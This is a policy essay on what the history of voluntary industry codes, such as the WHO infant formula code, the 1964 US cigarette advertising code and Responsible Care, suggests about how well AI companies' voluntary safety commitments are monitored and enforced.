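# What the record of voluntary industry health codes predicts for AI lab safety commitments

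## What a voluntary code is and why companies adopt one

A voluntary code is a written set of rules that companies agree to follow although no law requires them to. Such codes mostly cover conduct that can harm people outside the company, such as advertising alcohol where children will see it or releasing toxic waste from a factory. Self-regulation is when an industry writes, monitors or enforces the rules on its own conduct. Governments often like it as much as companies do. *Trends in the healthiness and nutrient composition of packaged products* (2024), a study of food in New Zealand, points out that government regulation is complicated and expensive to set up and enforce, and that companies fight it. *Complaints about Violations of Voluntary and Pharmaceutical Industry-Run Medicine Promotion Codes* (2023), which deals with Canada, notes that an industry knows its own current practices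 better than a government does.

Voluntary health codes are of three kinds. Some are written by the industry itself. American cigarette makers wrote one in 1964, and the trade associations of brewers, distillers and wine producers have done the same for alcohol. Others come from a public body, such as the code for makers of infant formula that the World Health Organization's member states adopted in 1981. In countries that have not made that code law, companies decide whether to follow it. The third kind combines industry rules with public power, as Britain's code on promoting medicines does. The Association of the British Pharmaceutical Industry writes the code, a separate authority administers it, and a government regulator serves as a legal backstop, meaning a law or public authority that can act when a company breaks a voluntary code.

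Companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, have made similar promises since 2023. Seven of them gave the White House a list of commitments that July, and others joined later. More promises followed at a summit in Seoul in 2024. Several companies also published safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous capabilities they test for and what they do when they find them. Six companies signed a new accord at the White House in September 2026. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), enforcement of such promises rests on reputation, contracts and pressure between companies. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that nobody had created a mechanism to monitor the 2023 commitments, and *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) describes laboratories that define safety,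 judge their own compliance and revise their commitments alone. These promises are little more than three years old, whereas researchers have had decades to watch what happened to the health codes. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) also draws on medical history to argue for outside checks on AI that do not wait for a catastrophe. It recalls that the United States made approval of medicines before sale compulsory only after a 1937 sulfanilamide product had killed over 100 people.

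### Why companies sign

The best-documented reason companies adopt voluntary codes is to delay, weaken or avoid binding rules, which is called pre-emption by self-regulation. Cigarette makers have done this since the 1960s, according to *As Long as It Comes off as a Cigarette Ad* (2020), and alcohol companies with similar codes have largely escaped the stricter advertising limits that tobacco now faces. *How does the alcohol industry attempt to influence marketing regulations?* (Savell, Fooks and Gilmore, 2015) reviewed 17 papers on the industry's political activity between 1990 and 2013. It recorded 14 uses of voluntary codes to influence marketing policy, more than of any other tactic. The count is a rough guide to how common the tactic is, because four of the 14 come from a single paper on Lesotho, Malawi, Uganda and Botswana, where the brewer SABMiller in effect drafted the national alcohol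 policy and filled it with self-regulation. Alcohol researchers also lack the kind of evidence that litigation produced on tobacco, when it forced tobacco companies to release millions of internal documents, so they have less direct evidence of what executives intended.

Voluntary agreements seem to pre-empt laws, at least sometimes. Buse, Tanaka and Hawkes (2017), in *Healthy people and healthy profits?*, report Hiilamo and Glantz's analysis of health warnings on cigarette packets. Countries that had avoided agreements with the tobacco industry in the early 1990s were more likely to adopt the graphic warnings that the international tobacco treaty later called for. This is a correlation, and governments that signed agreements may already have had little interest in passing a law.

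Fear of legislation can also make a code more effective. *Food Reformulation, Responsive Regulation, and "Regulatory Scaffolding"* (2015), on salt reduction in Australia and Britain, treats the threat of legislation as a strong incentive to comply with industry standards. The incentive presumably stays strong only while companies believe legislators might act.

A second motive is to repair a reputation, often one that a whole industry shares. Jennifer Nash, in a chapter for the US National Academies, observes that trade associations' environmental codes have emerged only in industries that the public distrusts or thinks unsafe. The standard case is the chemical industry, which the public blamed as a whole after a Union Carbide plant at Bhopal in India killed thousands of people in 1984. Favourable opinion of the American industry fell from 30% to 14% over the 1980s. In 1989 its trade association,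 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, created a code called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership.

*Greening Criminal Records* (Crippa and Kalatzi Pantera, 2024) measured the same motive in individual companies. It followed 771 American firms from 2010 to 2019 and compared those that went through a financial scandal with those that did not. The scandals had nothing to do with the environment, so the firms were probably not trying to stop a climate law. Firms adopted 24% more emission targets after a scandal, and the increase came from targets that are easier to meet. In a survey experiment with 1,752 Americans, those who read about corruption at an invented company rated its environmental profile about 27% worse. Reading that the company had also adopted an emission target undid part of the damage, so a modest promise can restore some goodwill even when it is unrelated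 to the offence.

Companies also want their competitors to carry the same costs. A brewer that gives up a profitable kind of advertisement may lose sales to a brewer that keeps it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) makes a similar argument about AI: one careless developer could devastate the whole industry, but each developer has a strong incentive to cut corners and leave most of the cost to the others, so they need some way of policing each other. A voluntary code is a poor tool for this if rivals can stay out. *The Public Health Responsibility Deal* (2018), a study of a set of voluntary agreements on public health, notes that British food retailers and manufacturers have asked their government for stronger measures to get "a level playing field".

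Some of the people who sign codes do worry about the harm, but outsiders find it hard to tell this concern from other motives because sincere and cynical companies can sign the same text. A better guide is how much a company must change to keep its promise. In *A critical interrogation of the legitimacy of commercial actors in food policy* (2025), an interviewee described a very large food retailer that had met its targets on salt, sugar and fat before it announced them. Some voluntary programmes do accompany real change, though. Average salt intake in Britain fell from 9.5 to 8.1 grams a day between 2001 and 2011, against an official goal of 6 grams. Buse and colleagues give part of the credit to voluntary changes in recipes, alongside public campaigns and better labels.

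### Free-riding

A firm free-rides on a code when it takes credit for membership without making the changes the code requires. Outsiders cannot easily tell which members have changed anything, since all of them can claim the same membership. Membership is worth most to the firms with the worst records, because after an accident they can cite it as evidence that they followed accepted practice.

King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested whether this happened with Responsible Care. American factories must report their toxic emissions to the government, so they could follow 3,606 chemical plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted emissions by toxicity and compared each plant's total with the amount predicted by its size and type of production. Firms that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members. In the simpler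 statistical models, members then improved more slowly than non-members. This difference was no longer statistically significant after controlling for fixed differences between firms, a method that relies only on the few firms that joined or left during the period. King and Lenox therefore urge caution about claiming that membership made firms worse, though they found no sign that it made them better. Members may also have reported their emissions more honestly, which would make them look dirtier relative to non-members than they were.

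The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over those years, so a member could truthfully report impressive progress even if the code had contributed nothing to it. Only a comparison with non-members can show whether the code made a difference.

Responsible Care had few ways to stop free-riding, and a board member called its approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Each firm assessed itself once a year and sent the result to the association, which had never expelled a firm for falling short.

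King and Lenox contrast this with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an association of American nuclear plant operators that had a good record of reducing accident risk. It twice gave the government regulator its own assessment of a member, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. This shows a trade association using the regulator's legal power, but the comparison cannot isolate the effect of that power because the nuclear industry also had fewer companies and less price competition.

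### When a breach pays

The economist Gary Becker, in *Crime and Punishment* (1968), analysed offending as a choice in which people weigh what they gain against the punishment they expect. The same reasoning gives a condition for compliance with a code. A self-interested firm complies when

G < p × (F + R)

where G is the gain from a breach (conduct that breaks a rule of the code), p is the probability of detection, F is the fine or other formal penalty, and R is the value of the reputation that the firm loses if someone exposes it. F and R together are the total penalty.

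In an invented example, a drinks company can earn an extra £1 million from a campaign that breaks its industry's code. If it is caught, it pays a £100,000 fine and loses £400,000 in sales through bad publicity. Nobody looks for breaches systematically, so the chance of being caught is 1 in 100.

| Fine | Lost reputation | Chance of detection | Expected cost | Does the £1,000,000 breach pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
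| £100,000 | £400,000 | 1% | £5,000 | Yes |
| £1,000,000 | £400,000 | 1% | £14,000 | Yes |
| £100,000 | £400,000 | 80% | £400,000 | Yes |
| £1,000,000 | £400,000 | 80% | £1,120,000 | No |

The tenfold fine in the second row does not deter the campaign, because it adds only £9,000 to the expected cost of a campaign worth £1,000,000. Better detection alone would not deter it either, because the original penalty is smaller than the gain even when discovery is certain.

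In principle, a large enough penalty can make up for poor detection, but here it would have to exceed £100 million in total. A state might impose a penalty that large, but a trade association hardly could. Antitrust law often restricts the penalties that competitors may agree to impose on each other, as King and Lenox point out, and a member that finds a fine too heavy can resign. A voluntary code therefore can't impose a penalty much worse for the firm than leaving would be, so it has to rely mostly on detection and reputation.

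Research on environmental violations suggests that companies lose little from damage to their reputation. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, found that American companies that broke environmental laws lost about as much market value as the legal penalties cost them, which leaves little loss to attribute to reputation. Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, repeated the study with newer data and again found no significant reputational penalty on average. Crippa and Kalatzi Pantera's survey found that the public thinks worse of a company after a scandal. These results are compatible if people disapprove of a company but keep buying from it, which seems plausible where the harm falls on someone other than the customer. When breaching a voluntary code carries no legal penalty, the reputational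 loss R may be almost the only penalty, and it may be small.

The condition assumes that companies act only on calculated self-interest, and some scholars think this misses how codes work. In their view, embarrassment in front of other chief executives, new professional norms and the exchange of good practice can change conduct without any fine. The chemical association itself considered shaming its most effective tool. Responsible Care is one case, but it was a favourable one for this theory because leading firms could press the laggards at thousands of meetings a year. Even so, its members did not improve more than non-members.

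### Six questions to ask of a code

According to Buse and colleagues, reviews of self-regulation have concluded that no single party should have disproportionate power, that there should be outside evaluation with compulsory public reporting, and that a suitable public body should provide oversight. In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, written later for the Tuck School of Business, King also lists impartial checks, along with pressure from campaigners or from the threat of law. These standards and the deterrence condition suggest six questions to ask about any voluntary code.

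1. **Who wrote it?** Companies are more likely to sign rules that they helped to draft, and the price may be weak rules. Interviewees in the food policy study said that government had built its agreements around what industry wanted.
2. **What does it leave out?** A firm can comply fully with a code that does not touch the harmful conduct. Responsible Care required "ongoing reduction" of waste and never said by how much.
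3. **Who looks for breaches?** Active monitoring means looking for them systematically instead of waiting for complaints, and it is the most direct way to raise p.
4. **Who rules on them?** Detection costs a company little if a panel of its peers then excuses the breach.
5. **What does a breach cost?** The answer has to include lost sales and bad publicity as well as any fine, and the total has to bear comparison with the gain.
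6. **Does a law stand behind it?** A government's sponsorship is not enough. Panjwani and Caraher, whose criticism of Britain's Public Health Responsibility Deal *How commerce influences health and oral health* (2026) quotes, concluded that being government-led "counts for little in the absence of sanctions".

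## Infant formula: the 1981 World Health Organization code

Some babies need a breast-milk substitute, which is infant formula or another milk product that companies market to replace breast milk. In the 1970s, campaigners accused manufacturers of promoting formula to mothers in poor countries who could not use it safely. Corporate Research Project's *Nestlé* recounts that these mothers often had to mix the powder with unclean water, and that many diluted the expensive product so much that their babies stayed malnourished. The World Health Organization (WHO) responded with a marketing code in 1981, and campaigners, auditors and researchers have checked companies against it since.

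### The boycott and the vote

The British charity War on Want published the report *The Baby Killer* in 1974. A Swiss group translated it as *Nestlé Kills Babies*, and Nestlé sued the group for libel. The campaign then grew in the United States, where an order of nuns sued Bristol-Myers in 1976 over its promotion of formula. The Minnesota Historical Society's *Action for Corporate Accountability* tells this history from the campaigners' own records, so it leans towards their view.

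The industry first tried its own code. In November 1975 its new trade association, the International Council of Infant Food Industries, adopted rules against promoting formula in ways that discouraged breastfeeding. Campaigners monitored the members and reported that they kept persuading mothers in developing countries to bottle-feed unnecessarily, according to an EBSCO reference article.

In July 1977 campaigners in Minnesota launched a boycott of Nestlé, which held at least half of the formula market in developing countries. According to WABA, an alliance of breastfeeding campaigners, the boycotters wanted Nestlé to stop advertising formula to consumers, giving free supplies to hospitals and employing "milk nurses" to promote it. At a Senate hearing Edward Kennedy asked whether a product that needs clean water and a literate parent could be safe where water was contaminated and many people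 could not read. By 1980 the boycott had spread to six more countries.

In October 1979, WHO and UNICEF, the United Nations children's fund, brought about 150 representatives of governments, campaign groups, the formula industry and other bodies to Geneva. The participants agreed by consensus that there should be an international code, and WHO then consulted companies as well as governments on successive drafts. The World Health Assembly, where WHO's member states vote, adopted the fourth draft on 21 May 1981 by 118 votes to 1. The United States voted against, and Argentina, Japan and South Korea abstained, according to a note to WHO's *Assembly Resolution on a Code of Marketing of Breastmilk Substitutes* (1981).

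The Assembly could have adopted the code as a regulation, which is binding under WHO's constitution. WHO's executive board unanimously proposed a recommendation instead, and the Assembly agreed. It urged governments to put the code into national law or "other suitable measures", but by the end of 1983 only 25 of WHO's 157 members had established national codes, according to McGraw Hill's *Nestle The Infant Formula Controversy*, a business-school case study.

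### What the code prohibits

WHO's *International Code of Marketing of Breast-milk Substitutes* (1981) covers formula, other foods and drinks that companies present as replacements for breast milk, and feeding bottles and teats. The main rules for companies are these:

- They should not advertise these products to the public or promote them in shops with displays, coupons or special sales.
- They should not give samples to mothers or pregnant women, or gifts that promote bottle-feeding. Marketing staff should not seek contact with these women at all.
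- They should not use hospitals and clinics for promotion, or offer health workers money or gifts to promote a product.
- They should not pay marketing staff bonuses based on sales of these products.
- Labels on infant formula should state that breastfeeding is superior and should carry no pictures of infants.

Two exceptions in the code later caused trouble. Companies may donate formula to institutions for infants who have to be fed on it, as long as they don't use the donations to win sales. They may also give health professionals "scientific and factual" information.

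The code makes governments responsible for monitoring. Companies should also hold themselves responsible for checking their own marketing "at every level", whether or not their government has acted. Non-governmental organisations are to report conduct that conflicts with the code to both the company and the government. WHO's director-general reports on progress every two years. The code sets no penalties and names no body to rule on disputed breaches, leaving both to national governments.

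### The Nestlé Infant Formula Audit Commission

Nestlé announced in May 1981 that it would support the code, then waited for countries to pass their own versions. Few did, so in February 1982 it issued instructions to its marketing staff based on its best understanding of the code. Within a few months it had also created the Nestlé Infant Formula Audit Commission to check its compliance. McGraw Hill dates the commission to May 1982, while Multinational Monitor's *Nestle Claiming New Reforms* (1982), written that November, gives March.

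Nestlé's commission is the closest precedent in the health codes for the auditors that AI companies are to hire under the September 2026 accord. Nestlé paid for it and set it up through a corporate office, the Nestlé Coordination Center for Nutrition. According to the Minnesota Historical Society, the office's job was to defuse the formula issue and improve the company's image in the United States. The commission's chairman was Edmund Muskie, a former senator and secretary of state, whose reputation gave it a public standing that an internal compliance department would have lacked.

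The commission investigated accusations from the boycott's organisers, decided whether they were valid and recommended action to Nestlé, but it could not impose fines. Because it relied on complaints, campaigners did much of the work of finding violations, at their own expense.

Muskie and Greenwald (1986), in *The Nestle Infant Formula Audit Commission as a Model*, called the commission's creation a "high-risk innovative move" and judged it instrumental in settling the controversy. Muskie chaired the commission, so his verdict deserves somewhat less weight, but the dates are consistent with it. In 1984 Nestlé agreed with the boycott's negotiating committee to abide by the code, and the campaigners called off the boycott. The commission may well have helped by giving the two sides a place to argue about specific accusations.

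Still, Nestlé reached that agreement by negotiating directly with the campaigners, after seven years of boycott. Most code breaches never attract such a large reputational penalty, and Nestlé probably would not have created the audit commission without it. Nobody can now separate the commission's effect from that of the boycott.

Critics doubted that the commission was independent. The Minnesota Historical Society calls it "purportedly independent", and in 1982 Multinational Monitor suggested that Nestlé might have stepped up only its public relations. That October, within months of the commission's creation, Muskie appeared at a Nestlé press conference and praised the company's willingness to change its marketing. The praise may have been deserved, but giving it at Nestlé's own press conference made it harder for outsiders to trust any later finding in the company's favour.

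The campaigners expected Nestlé to comply only under continued pressure, so after the settlement they built and funded their own monitoring programme in other countries rather than rely on the commission. Campaigners relaunched the boycott in 1988, and the American group joined in 1989, citing continued violations. The commission, which closed in 1991, had therefore already lost the confidence of the people whose complaints it was supposed to hear.

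The renewed dispute was mainly about free formula for hospitals, which the code permits only within limits. Nestlé replied that it gave supplies only after health officials had filled in "request forms". Campaigners told Multinational Monitor (1988) that the company prompted these requests by sending health workers promotional literature. One of them, Nancy Gaschott, said that sales representatives offered doctors cash grants, equipment or conference sponsorship in return for access to the wards. If the campaigners were right, an auditor who examined only the forms would have found nothing wrong. To discover the breach, the auditor would have had to ask doctors what they had received before they signed.

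### How campaigners and auditors look for breaches

Most of the evidence against Nestlé came from the International Baby Food Action Network (IBFAN), which campaigners founded in 1979. It is a watchdog, an organisation outside industry and government that documents and publishes breaches. It began with offices in Switzerland, Malaysia and the United States, and relied on member groups elsewhere. It once called itself a "paper tiger" because it had no formal power.

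The network's researchers visited maternity wards, interviewed staff and parents, photographed posters and collected advertisements, packaging and leaflets. The network compared this material with the code and sent reports of violations to its members, who used them in campaigns and negotiations. According to WABA, the network found that Nestlé and other manufacturers were breaking almost all of the code's provisions.

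Such evidence can prove that a breach happened, because anyone can compare a photographed label with the rules. It is much weaker on how common breaches are, because campaigners tend to look where they expect to find them and have an interest in finding them. Even so, governments and international bodies have come to depend on the network's knowledge. Its legal documentation centre led IBFAN's work on a 2016 report on national formula laws, prepared with WHO and UNICEF, according to PAHO's *Laws to protect breastfeeding inadequate in most countries*. The centre also compiles the code together with the resolutions the Assembly has added since 1981.

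The accounting firm PwC has used a more systematic method to check Nestlé for FTSE4Good, a stock market index that admits formula makers only if they meet its marketing criteria. For a verification in Nigeria and Thailand, PwC (2017) aimed to visit 30 health facilities in each country. It chose two or three facilities in each district and picked two or three health professionals at random in each facility. It also inspected shops within three kilometres and monitored the media during December 2016. Four people worked for three weeks in each country.

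Random selection within a facility stops both the company and its critics from choosing the witnesses. But even with a perfect sample, an auditor can only detect breaches of the rules it has been told to apply. PwC tests Nestlé against the index's criteria, while others test it against the whole code. In a later verification report on Nestlé in the Philippines, PwC warns that the number of findings may differ for this reason.

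### Policies narrower than the code

Many manufacturers have written marketing policies of their own, and these usually promise less than the code requires. The Access to Nutrition Initiative (ATNI), a nonprofit organisation that governments and philanthropies fund, compares the two in ATNI's *BMS Marketing Index 2024* (2024). Only eight of the 18 companies it assessed had a policy on marketing breast-milk substitutes at all. The policies that existed could be narrower than the code in three ways:

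- **Product.** Nestlé's policy leaves out formulas for special medical purposes.
- **The child's age.** A policy may cover formula for the first six months or the first year and leave out "growing-up milks" for older children.
- **Country.** Nestlé applies its rules on formula for babies under six months everywhere, but its rules on formula for babies of six to twelve months only in some markets.

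Suppose a company promises not to advertise formula for babies under a year old, then runs an online campaign for a milk aimed at two-year-olds. It can truthfully report full compliance with its own policy, even though the campaign breaches the code as WHO now interprets it.

The companies' narrower reading has some support in the original text. The code defines infant formula as a product for the first four to six months of life. When the Norwegian health official Torbjørn Mork introduced the draft to the Assembly in 1981, he explained that foods given after that period complement breast milk rather than replace it, and would fall under the code only if a company marketed them as substitutes. WHO's 2016 guidance is broader, and WHO now checks whether national laws cover milk products for children up to 36 months. ATNI (2021) adopted the definitions in both the code and the 2016 guidance,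 so it holds companies to a broader standard than the one governments voted for in 1981.

The wider standard is reasonable because an advertisement for a toddler milk can also promote an infant formula sold under the same brand. But it means that some of the gap between company reports and outside assessments reflects a disagreement about what the rules are. The rest of the gap is harder to excuse, because under the 1981 text companies were supposed to follow the code even in countries where they found compliance inconvenient or the government had not acted.

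### The Access to Nutrition index

The 2024 index covers companies with an estimated 76% of global sales of breast-milk substitutes. None complied fully with the code. The Dutch dairy company FrieslandCampina scored highest, at 37%. Danone, Hain Celestial, H&H and Nestlé scored between 20% and 33%, five others scored lower, and eight scored zero.

ATNI builds the score from two assessments. One examines a company's policies and management systems, including which products and countries they cover and how open the company is about them. The other examines its marketing in China, Germany, Indonesia, Vietnam and the United States. For this, ATNI checked product labels, online shops and other online media, and traditional media such as television. A company with good policies can therefore still get a low total. FrieslandCampina scored 64% for its policies and systems, so its marketing score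 must have been far below its total of 37%. If the two parts counted equally, it would have been about 10%.

The study of the five markets found 1,614 breaches:

| Where ATNI found the breach | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Online media and online shops | 980 | 61% |
| Product labels | 496 | 31% |
| Traditional media, mostly television | 138 | 9% |

Of the labels the study examined, 98% broke at least one rule, for example by making a claim about the product or by omitting a statement on the importance of breastfeeding. Labels are the easiest marketing for anyone to check, and companies have complete control over them. Companies evidently break these rules because they don't accept them or expect no consequences, rather than because they expect to escape detection.

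The number of breaches is a poor guide to which company behaves worst. Danone had the most, with 290, and Nestlé had 219, yet both were among the five highest scorers. Researchers have more to examine when a large company sells many products in several of the five countries. ATNI attributed no breaches to Hero or Lactalis, yet both scored zero overall. The totals also don't show how many people saw each advertisement, so a minor fault on a label counts the same as a national campaign.

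More than half of the breaches (893) concerned growing-up milks. ATNI takes this as a sign that stricter rules on advertising formula for younger babies have worked. That is plausible, but companies may also have moved their promotion to the products that laws and company policies leave out. Both explanations fit the count, and both could be true.

ATNI found some progress since its previous index in 2021. FrieslandCampina now applies its policy on infant formula in every market. It also follows its own commitments on milks for children aged six to 36 months where local rules on those products are weaker. Nestlé extended its policy on formula for infants under six months to all markets, and Abbott revised its policy.

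It is much harder to tell whether the industry as a whole improved, because ATNI added 11 companies to the index in 2024. Only seven of the 18 had been in the earlier index, and six of the eight that scored zero were newcomers. Adding these companies lowers the industry average and raises the number of breaches even if no company changed its behavior. A fair comparison would follow the same seven companies in the same countries under the same scoring rules.

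### National laws and their enforcement

WHO and UNICEF track how far governments have turned the code into law. They give each country up to 100 points for the provisions in its legislation and call a law "substantially aligned" with the code if it scores 75 or more. Voluntary agreements receive no points, and WHO Western Pacific's *Breastfeeding for a sustainable start in life* (2026) puts countries that have only a voluntary agreement in the same category as countries that have taken no action.

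In March 2024, 146 of 194 countries had put at least part of the code into law, according to WHO and UNICEF's *Marketing of breast-milk substitutes* (2024). Thirty-three had laws substantially aligned with the code, 40 had moderately aligned laws, 73 had only some of its provisions and 48 had none. The total has risen from 25 national codes in 1983. Progress has continued in places since 2024, and by February 2026 eight countries in WHO's Western Pacific region had substantially aligned laws, while ten still had no legal measures.

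Enforcement lags well behind. Lawmakers often wrote down what companies may not do without arranging for anyone to catch them doing it:

| What the law contains | Countries | Share of the 146 |
|---|---|---|
| Penalties for violations | 93 | 64% |
| A named body responsible for monitoring | 86 | 59% |
| Procedures for imposing penalties | 27 | 18% |
| Procedures for monitoring | 24 | 16% |
| A requirement that monitoring and enforcement be independent of commercial influence | 17 | 12% |

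These figures somewhat understate the position in Europe, because the European Union's directive leaves monitoring and penalties to its member states, and WHO had no information on what each had arranged. But the scoring system can overstate how closely a country's law follows the code, because monitoring and enforcement account for only 10 of the 100 points. A law with no enforcement provisions could still score 90 and count as substantially aligned.

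Countries with stronger laws have higher breastfeeding rates. PMNCH's *World Breastfeeding Week* (2026) reports that exclusive breastfeeding averages 54% in countries with substantially aligned laws and 24% in countries with none. WHO's *Marketing of breast-milk substitutes* (2026), the latest global status report, also finds higher rates where laws follow the code more closely. The 2024 edition broke the comparison down by enforcement. Where the law contained at least three of the five provisions in the table, 53% of infants under six months were exclusively breastfed. Where it contained none, the figure was 27%, about the same as in countries with no law.

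WHO and UNICEF conclude that the laws work, but only when they are effectively monitored and enforced. The pattern fits that conclusion but doesn't prove it, because governments that care about breastfeeding probably also pay for counselling, maternity leave and better hospital care. A country where most mothers already breastfeed may also find it easier to pass a strict law. In Sierra Leone, for example, the rate of exclusive breastfeeding rose from 32% in 2013 to 51% in 2021, but parliament passed its strong formula law only in July 2021, so the law can't explain much of the rise.

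Companies have fought such laws even where their industry professes support for the code. WHO and UNICEF report that industry groups in Sierra Leone lobbied members of parliament, offered money to trade unions and civil society groups to oppose the bill, and tried to have the fines reduced, but these efforts failed. Azerbaijan's 2003 law followed much of the code, but amendments in 2016 removed its bans on pictures of children on packaging and on company sponsorship of events.

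Formula companies argue that governments with strict laws are going too far. When the Pakistani province of Sindh passed a new law in 2023, industry groups told foreign embassies that it would limit access to formula. Five baby food companies then challenged it in the provincial High Court as unconstitutional. WHO and UNICEF see such cases as a way to frighten other governments out of legislating. Companies are entitled to test a law in court, and some restrictions may go further than they need to. But the lawsuit also suggests that these companies see a binding law as a greater constraint than the voluntary code, since they were willing to pay to fight it in court.

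## Tobacco: the 1964 Cigarette Advertising Code and its successors

American cigarette makers wrote their own code, which on paper was much stricter than the infant formula code. An administrator from outside the industry had to approve advertisements before they ran, and he could fine a company up to $100,000 for a breach. But the code changed cigarette advertising very little, and the industry soon dismantled its enforcement. Lawsuits later gave researchers access to the companies' files, so they can describe the purpose of tobacco's voluntary codes with unusual confidence.

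### A code to head off a rule

On 11 January 1964 the US Surgeon General published a report naming smoking as a cause of lung cancer. About a week later the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, proposed a rule requiring a strong health warning on every cigarette packet and in every advertisement. It also proposed banning any suggestion that smoking was healthy or safe.

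Pontius (1966), in *Decision and Aftermath*, traced the industry's response from trade magazines, congressional hearings and his own contacts in advertising. At FTC hearings in March, the industry's representatives argued that only Congress could make the rule under consideration, and said the companies had been working on their own advertising code. Senator Maurine Neuberger called self-regulation "at best fantasy and at worst a dilatory tactic". About six weeks after the hearings, nine manufacturers announced the code. By then, one of their lawyers had spoken to the Justice Department about the antitrust risks.

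Sales had already begun to recover. In June, Time's *Tobacco* (1964) reported that April shipments were almost 5% higher than a year earlier. Smokers were therefore no longer putting much pressure on the industry, but the FTC still was.

### What the code required

The main rules were these:

- Companies could not advertise in programmes or publications "directed primarily" to people under 21, in school or college media, or in comics. They could not give samples to people under 21 or promote cigarettes on campuses.
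- Smokers in advertisements had to be at least 25 and look it. Athletes could not appear as smokers, and celebrities from the entertainment world could not give testimonials.
- Advertisements could not present smoking as essential to social prominence, distinction, success or sexual attraction.
- Companies could make a health claim only if the administrator found it significant and scientifically sound, accepted a disclaimer, or judged the claim immaterial.

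The code gave its administrator "complete and final authority" to decide whether an advertisement complied, and let him publicise breaches. Neither he nor his staff could work for a tobacco manufacturer or own shares in one. The companies chose Robert Meyner, a former governor of New Jersey, who began by consulting the FTC, the Surgeon General and anti-smoking groups.

Few voluntary codes have had so many of the features that reviews of self-regulation recommend. But the code did not require a health warning, the measure the industry feared most. Only the administrator could take legal action over a breach, so smokers and health charities could not enforce the rules. The maximum fine was also modest compared with the $1 million to $10 million a year that companies spent advertising a single brand.

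The size of the fine may have mattered less here than in other codes. The administrator reviewed advertisements before the public saw them, so the code's effect depended heavily on how he interpreted the rules.

### What changed in the advertisements

The code took effect on 1 January 1965. Meyner said he was reviewing 30 or 40 items a day and had demanded changes to most of the advertisements that companies submitted. Pontius compared advertisements from before and after that date. Pall Mall, Chesterfield and Lucky Strike had changed little or not at all, and most other brands had changed only details:

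| Brand | Before the code took effect | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Camel (television) | Men fly a weather plane through a hurricane, then relax with a Camel | The same pictures, but the narrator treats the flight as a day at the office |
| Newport | "Newport smokes fresher" | "Newport tastes fresher" |
| Marlboro | "Marlboro Country", with a "Selectrate" filter | "Marlboro Country", without the word "Selectrate" |
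| Carlton | Laboratory figures for tar and nicotine | The words "light" and "mild", with drawings of smokers |

Meyner had apparently objected that the Camel commercial linked smoking with success or distinction. The company recorded a new soundtrack for about $400 but kept the film, which still showed brave men coming out of a storm and lighting cigarettes.

Before the code took effect, Meyner had said he would judge the total impression an advertisement made. Pontius concluded that in practice Meyner judged words and phrases, which let agencies keep their campaigns and adjust the wording. Meyner also did not actively monitor the rule on where companies could advertise. He relied on manufacturers to decide whether a television programme appealed to people under 21, and said he did not check audiences.

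Under the code, models looked older, young people's heroes stopped endorsing cigarettes, and some of the most blatant health claims for filters disappeared. Pontius judged the advertisements himself, without a scoring method or a second reader, so another observer might have seen more change. But he declined to say whether smoking caused cancer, so he was hardly an anti-smoking campaigner. The FTC's chairman, Paul Rand Dixon, also found "no material improvements in cigarette advertising", although he had an interest in defending his own rule.

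Carlton's missing figures point to a different problem, the loss of competition over health. In *Cigarette Advertising, Health Information and Regulation Before 1970*, the FTC economist Calfee (1985) argued that restrictions on health advertising had protected cigarette companies from each other. He pointed out that a small company can win customers by hinting that its brand is less dangerous, even though the hint reminds everyone that smoking is dangerous. Between 1957 and 1960, when the FTC tolerated frequent advertisements about tar and nicotine, the average content of both fell by more than a third. The decline slowed after the FTC arranged an industry-wide agreement that ended these advertisements.

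A federal judge later found that low-tar cigarettes did not significantly reduce harm, so they probably helped smokers less than Calfee assumed. But his argument about incentives still applies to other industries. Where companies could compete to make a safer product, a code that stops them from comparing their products' safety may slow their progress.

### How the code lost its enforcement

The FTC adopted its rule in June 1964 despite the code, but Congress asked it to wait. At hearings the next year, lawmakers from tobacco states argued for a bill that would give the industry a chance to show what its code could do. The resulting act required a mild warning on packets and barred the FTC for three years from requiring one in advertisements. Pontius thought the code had helped to win this delay. It is uncertain how much the code contributed, because the industry also had powerful allies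 in Congress and many medical witnesses who called the evidence against smoking inconclusive.

Pontius predicted that the code would be much weaker, or gone, by 1969. Cigarette companies had already retreated from health claims twice, once for two years and once for four, before reversing course. Calfee notes that by 1966 they disagreed over whether to keep the code's restrictions on tar and nicotine advertising, because the FTC had reversed its position and now wanted companies to publish the figures.

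*The tobacco industry's code of advertising in the United States* (Richards, Tye and Fischer, 1996) compared cigarette advertising since 1964 with the code's provisions. It found that companies had regularly broken the major provisions "in the spirit and the letter". The industry had "quietly dismantled" the code's administration and enforcement soon after adopting it, and left them out of the revised text in 1990. Throughout, it cited the code as evidence that it promoted tobacco responsibly, to avoid local, state and federal regulation. Nobody outside the industry could prevent the changes, just as nobody outside Anthropic could prevent it from withdrawing its pledge to pause.

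The code's wording left companies so much room that breaches of its spirit are partly a matter of opinion. Few advertisements present smoking as "essential" to success, for example. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids (1996) reported that R.J. Reynolds was promoting Camel with a cartoon camel that gambled in Las Vegas and with giveaways of concert tickets and trips to parties. The 1964 text required drawings of smokers to look at least 25, but a cartoon camel has no obvious age. An administrator could have ruled on whether the campaign appealed to teenagers, but the code no longer provided for one.

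Health claims were just as hard to identify. Calfee quotes a 1985 magazine advertisement that told readers to try Vantage "if you must smoke". It made no explicit health claim, but a worried smoker could easily infer one.

### The same idea abroad

The companies also promoted voluntary codes in countries that were considering advertising bans. In India, three rival cigarette companies with ties to British American Tobacco (BAT) or Philip Morris set up a lobby group, the Tobacco Institute of India, in 1992. When the health ministry drafted a bill to ban tobacco advertising two years later, the institute promoted a voluntary code instead. *Tobacco industry thwarts ad ban legislation in India in the 1990s* (Yadav and Glantz, 2022) found that a BAT manager in London had steered the work on the code. A BAT director also asked the British High Commission to lobby the Indian government for a voluntary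 approach.

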